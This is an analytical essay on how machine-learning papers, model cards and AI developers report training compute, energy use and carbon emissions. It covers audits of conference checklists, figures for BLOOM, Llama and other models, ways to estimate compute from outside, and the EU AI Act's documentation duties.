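Several groups have recently used language models to search thousands of papers for information about computing. They found that researchers now describe their hardware much more often but rarely say how much computation they used.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these audits, covering 13,921 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. The share of papers naming a specific GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share giving both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. The audit used software to extract these details, and the software's answers agreed well with those of people who read 400 of the papers.

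Part of this rise may come from wider use of GPUs rather than better disclosure. The percentages include papers that used no GPUs, and GPU use probably grew as large language models spread.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. Their software found the number of GPUs in only 16.5% of 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt. However, the software missed many GPU counts. In 312 papers that people also checked, the people found a count in 172 and the software found one in 116. The figures from Chen and colleagues are therefore the better guide for NLP.

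The number of GPUs a team used does not show how much computation it did, because eight GPUs may have run for an hour or for a month. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that reported GPUs and found that only 38.3% gave any indication of the amount of computation, such as its duration or the number of runs. Even these details were usually too incomplete to calculate GPU-hours. The check covered only passages about GPUs, so it may have missed details elsewhere in the papers.

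Published figures also often leave out part of the project, as *Green AI* had warned. Hao and colleagues asked researchers how many GPUs they had used and could compare the answers with the published numbers for 140 papers. The researchers had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46.4% of cases, fewer in 15%, and the same number in 38.6%. Some said they had left experiments out of the final paper, and others had used several set-ups but reported only the main one.

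A paper can also answer "yes" on a checklist without reporting all of its compute. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) answers "yes" to the NeurIPS question about computing resources and points to an appendix on "the experiments that required considerable compute". Leaving out small experiments may be reasonable, but the appendix then covers less than the total that *Green AI* asked for.

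Readers can now check such answers in NLP as well. ARR announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that it would publish the completed forms with accepted papers. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the first 3,214 forms.

Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about reproducibility, including the one about computation, than to most questions about ethics and social impact. But many put little effort into explaining a "no". In the main track, 44.9% of these explanations were missing or no longer than ten words, though a short explanation can be adequate, so length is only a rough measure of quality. About 15.5% of main-track forms contained contradictory answers, such as a "no" to a general question followed by a "yes" to one that depended on it, but only 2.8% had them in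 the section on computational experiments.

More than half of authors did not discuss any risks, the one item on the form that mentions the environment.

NeurIPS papers also report computation far more often than environmental impact. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner searched all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025 for *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026). About 40% reported their compute use in some way, but only about 1% mentioned sustainability or environmental impact, so no more than that can have given an emissions figure. Environmental disclosure is rarer still among published models. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.2% of those on the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclose any environmental footprint.

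McGinness and colleagues chose their software by comparing several language models on 200 papers. The five strongest agreed more than 90% of the time, but they could make the same mistakes, so the 40% is approximate. The gap between 40% and 1% is too large to result from such errors.

The most obvious explanation for the difference is that NeurIPS asks about computation but not emissions. Hao and colleagues also found that authors tended to report GPU details more often at conferences that required them. Neither fact proves that the conferences' forms caused the difference, and hours and chip types are also easier to report than emissions.

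If the forms did change what papers report, *Green AI* deserves some of the credit, mainly in NLP. But papers still leave out a project's total compute more often than any other figure, though it is the one Schwartz and colleagues most wanted to see.

McGinness and colleagues want conferences to require every paper to state its total carbon emissions. If NeurIPS did so, researchers could run the same search on papers from before and after the change. That would give much better evidence than the 2020 checklists did of how a form affects what papers report.

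## Disclosures by developers: training compute, energy and emissions

Conferences can ask researchers about compute and energy when they submit papers, but many of the largest models come from companies that publish their own reports. Some developers began reporting the compute, energy or emissions of training, especially those that release their models' weights (the learned numbers, which others can download and run). Others stopped, including OpenAI, which disclosed its training compute in 2020 but withheld it in 2023.

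### Reporting and withholding, 2020–2023

OpenAI reported in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 that training the model took about 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FPO). In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the training compute, the hardware or the size of the model, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models.

BigScience, an international group of researchers, trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French supercomputer. In *BLOOM* (2022), they reported that the final training run used 433 MWh of electricity and emitted 25 tons of CO2e. They also estimated that this run caused about 37% of the emissions from all the project's computation, which implies a total of nearly 70 tons. Intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest. This estimate is close to what *Green AI* requested, the total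 computation behind a result, but it is measured in emissions instead of FPO.

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the first Llama language models, estimated energy use from GPU-hours. It then estimated emissions for the Llama models, BLOOM and Meta's earlier OPT model using the average carbon intensity of US electricity, 0.385 kg of CO2e per kWh.

Training BLOOM produced lower emissions than training OPT, but would have produced higher emissions on the same grid. Meta's researchers estimated 27 tons for BLOOM and 82 for OPT on the grids where the models were trained. Dividing each figure by the carbon intensity of its grid gives about 474 MWh for BLOOM and 355 MWh for OPT. At the US average carbon intensity, BLOOM would have emitted about 182 tons and OPT about 137. BLOOM used a third more energy than OPT but emitted a third as much because French electricity is low in carbon. For this reason,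 *Green AI* had warned against comparing methods by their emissions.

Meta later published GPU-hours and emissions in its model cards, the short documents that developers release with a model to explain how they made it and how people should use it. The card for Llama 3.1 (2024) gives 39.3 million GPU-hours and two totals for emissions. The total based on the local grids is 11,390 tons. The other is zero because Meta buys enough renewable energy to match its electricity use, so that total can't be used to estimate how much computation the training took.

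### The Allen Institute's own models

The Allen Institute, where Schwartz and colleagues wrote *Green AI*, has come closest to meeting their first request for models of this kind. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison, Na and colleagues assessed a series of the institute's models, which had between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters (those a model uses for any one token, or word-piece) and were trained on up to 5.6 trillion tokens. The researchers included Jesse Dodge and Emma Strubell, who had each co-written one of the two 2019 papers.

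Morrison and colleagues found that developing the models had about 50% as much environmental impact as training them, so a developer who reported only the final training runs would leave out about a third of the combined impact. They noted that many developers publish estimates for final runs but say little about development, hardware manufacturing or water use.

They believed they were the first to measure and report the impact of a large language model's development. But BigScience had already published an estimate for BLOOM that put 63% of the impact outside the final training run, and OPT's developers had said that experiments and comparisons roughly doubled their model's footprint.

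These shares are far smaller than the one Strubell and colleagues found in 2019, for a project that took about 2,000 times as much computation as training a single model. This is probably because nobody can afford to train a very large model thousands of times. Developers do most of their experiments on smaller versions, so the number of experiments (H in *Green AI*'s cost equation) can be high while the cost per example (E) and the dataset size (D) stay low for most runs. Reporting only the final run is therefore less misleading for large models than it was for the smaller models of 2019, though it still omits a lot of computation.

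The Allen Institute had less reason than most developers to keep such figures private, because it is a nonprofit that publishes its models for other researchers to study. Its work shows that a developer can calculate them, but provides little evidence of whether *Green AI* persuaded anyone else to do so.

### Releases in late 2026

Leading developers now publish long documents about their models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than 50 cards, most from 2025 and 2026. But these documents are usually meant mainly to describe what a model can do and how safe it is.

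Google DeepMind says in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that its model cards provide essential information, including "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on safeguards, monitoring and the risk of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 introduces two versions of one model with different safeguards. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify how it had tested the model's alignment.

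The table covers six recent releases. "Not found" is weaker than "withheld", since a developer may have published the figure somewhere else.

| Model | Training compute | Chip-hours | Energy | Emissions | Related information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | More than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | None found |
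| Gemini 4 (Google) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | None found |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | More post-training compute than Kimi K3 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Types of chip; efficiency relative to another model |
| Newest OLMo (Allen Institute) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | The 2025 study covers earlier models |

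The related information that developers disclose is mostly about scale or relative improvement. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's gains to "substantially larger post-training compute", meaning the computation used to improve a model after it has learned from its main body of text. It does not give the amount of compute before or after the increase.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's announcement a launch post rather than a technical report, but praised as unusually frank a section on how Moonshot had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks on software. Moonshot was evidently open about this risk, but it did not report the resources used to train the model.

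Amazon estimated that Ergo's base model was 19.6 times as efficient as Kimi K2's on code and 5.9 times as efficient on documents (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo*). Such ratios are useful for judging progress, but they do not show how much compute either model needed.

Amazon gave much more precise figures for using Ergo. Its launch announcement reported that the model averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on an internal coding test, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Amazon, 2026). *Green AI* had called for reporting the price of running a model as well as the price of developing and training it. Companies have a commercial reason to publish the price of running a model because customers pay it.

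### Estimating training compute from outside

When a developer gives no total, outsiders can estimate training compute in two ways. One starts from the model and its data:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 3.3 × 10^11 operations. Training on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, and training on 40 trillion would take twice as many. An outsider who knows the model's size therefore also needs the number of training tokens to estimate the compute.

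The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak rate and the fraction of that rate the job achieves. For GPT-6 Astra, the number of chips comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. A 30-day run would have taken at least 72 million GPU-hours, and a 90-day run at least 216 million.

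Even the chip count could be misread. Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, named a product that links 72 GPUs in a rack, and PC Gamer wrote in one sentence that OpenAI had used 100,000 racks, which would be 7.2 million GPUs. Brockman's remark and the article's headline indicate that the 100,000 figure refers to individual GPUs.

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of models that includes many estimates of training compute. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) used this database to estimate environmental impacts, with missing values inferred. Most of the results were close to published figures, but the estimate for BLOOM was 220 tons of CO2e, compared with a published range of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. An estimate of FPO would have avoided this error, since FPO does not depend on either.

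Their estimate for GPT-4 was 15,000 tons, within the reference range of 12,000 to 15,000. This agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because OpenAI had not published the model's training compute or hardware. The reference range was therefore also an outside estimate, and the two may agree because they share an assumption.

The researchers also left out development runs. They said these could make up at least half of the total footprint, citing Morrison and colleagues and the BLOOM study. BLOOM's share of 63% supports this, but Morrison and colleagues' figure works out to only a third.

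### Counts of disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored major developers out of 100 on what they disclose about building and releasing their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the drop overstates how much any one developer's practice worsened, because the 2025 edition also changed some of the questions and added new companies.

Companies tended to disclose tests of their models' capabilities and risks but said less about their methods. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, all finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggested that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. If so, a request like *Green AI*'s would have little influence on them, because it offers credit for disclosure but doesn't penalize companies that withhold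 information.

The index combines many subjects, so its average is only indirect evidence about compute and energy. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined environmental costs and concluded that transparency had decreased as models grew. They argued that people then fill the gap with inaccurate estimates, or with accurate ones that lose their context as they spread. Strubell, a co-author, had experienced this with the famous comparison with five cars.

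Reporting was also uncommon among developers of smaller models. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño and Martínez-Fernández, 2023) analysed carbon data for 1,417 models on Hugging Face, where developers can add an emissions figure to a model's card. It found that the share of models with such a figure had stalled. The average reported footprint had fallen slightly over two years, but this does not show that training had become cleaner, because developers of the models that took the most compute to train may not have reported. The low share in *Hugging Carbon* shows that reporting was still rare in 2026.

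### Energy per query

Some companies have begun to publish how much energy their models use to answer a question. In August 2025, Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh. The figure covered chips, idle machines and cooling, but not training.

At that rate, about 1.8 billion prompts would use as much electricity as BLOOM's final training run. But nobody can use the energy per prompt to calculate how much energy it took to train the model. Nobody can calculate the service's total energy use either, unless Google also publishes the number of prompts. That total can rise even as the energy per prompt falls.

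BigScience separated the emissions from training BLOOM, 25 tons, from those of running it, which it estimated at about 20 kg a day on 16 GPUs in a US data centre. At that rate, the service would take about 1,250 days, or nearly three and a half years, to match the emissions from the final training run. A popular commercial model runs on far more than 16 GPUs, so its emissions from use would match those from training much sooner, relative to the size of the training run. This gives companies a good reason to measure energy per query, but not to stop reporting on training.

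### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record more than any conference form does. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must document the training time and the computational resources used for training, for example as a number of FPO. They must also document the model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the compute if they have no measurement. The Act does not require them to document carbon emissions.

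Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities on request, but they do not have to publish it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

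The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 FPO, and providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches that threshold. A model with 55 billion active parameters would cross it after training on about 30 trillion tokens. Lawmakers used FPO, the unit that *Green AI* recommended, largely for safety reasons, as a rough sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be.

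The same article also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In response, OpenAI published the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) for its latest major model, dated the day before the system card. The summary covers the types and quantities of data. If the Act had also required providers to publish the compute and energy figures, readers would probably have them for every major model on the European market.

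For now, governments and international bodies rely mainly on voluntary reporting to inform the public. In February 2025, France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which offers guides and tools for measuring the footprint of AI systems. *The environmental impacts of AI* (2026) recommends using labels and indicators to encourage voluntary reporting, since ambitious international regulation "seems unrealistic at present". It also says environmental transparency is a low priority for many AI companies.

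### Why some developers report and others do not

Competition explains OpenAI's change of course better than the debate over efficiency does. Knowing a model's training compute helps rivals work out how it was built and how much it would cost to match. A company that releases its weights has less to protect, because anyone can count the parameters. This fits the detailed reports for BLOOM and Llama, though Moonshot's vague remark about post-training compute suggests that developers who release weights do not always fully disclose the compute they used.

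Competition can also encourage developers to disclose a large number when it is good publicity. Huang's company sells the chips that OpenAI used, and Brockman had a record to announce, but neither had the same reason to disclose energy use or emissions.

The developers who did report energy and emissions were mostly following research on AI's carbon footprint. Meta's researchers took their energy formula from a 2022 paper by Wu and colleagues and used emissions as their main measure of environmental impact. That research draws more on Strubell and colleagues' 2019 estimates than on *Green AI*, which favored floating-point operations (FPO) as a measure and did not recommend reporting emissions.

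*Green AI*'s influence is clearest in research about disclosure. Castaño and Martínez-Fernández listed "green AI" among their study's subject terms, and Dodge helped carry out the Allen Institute's accounting. Both suggest that the paper shaped how researchers study the problem, but they are not evidence that it changed what OpenAI, Google or Meta chose to publish.
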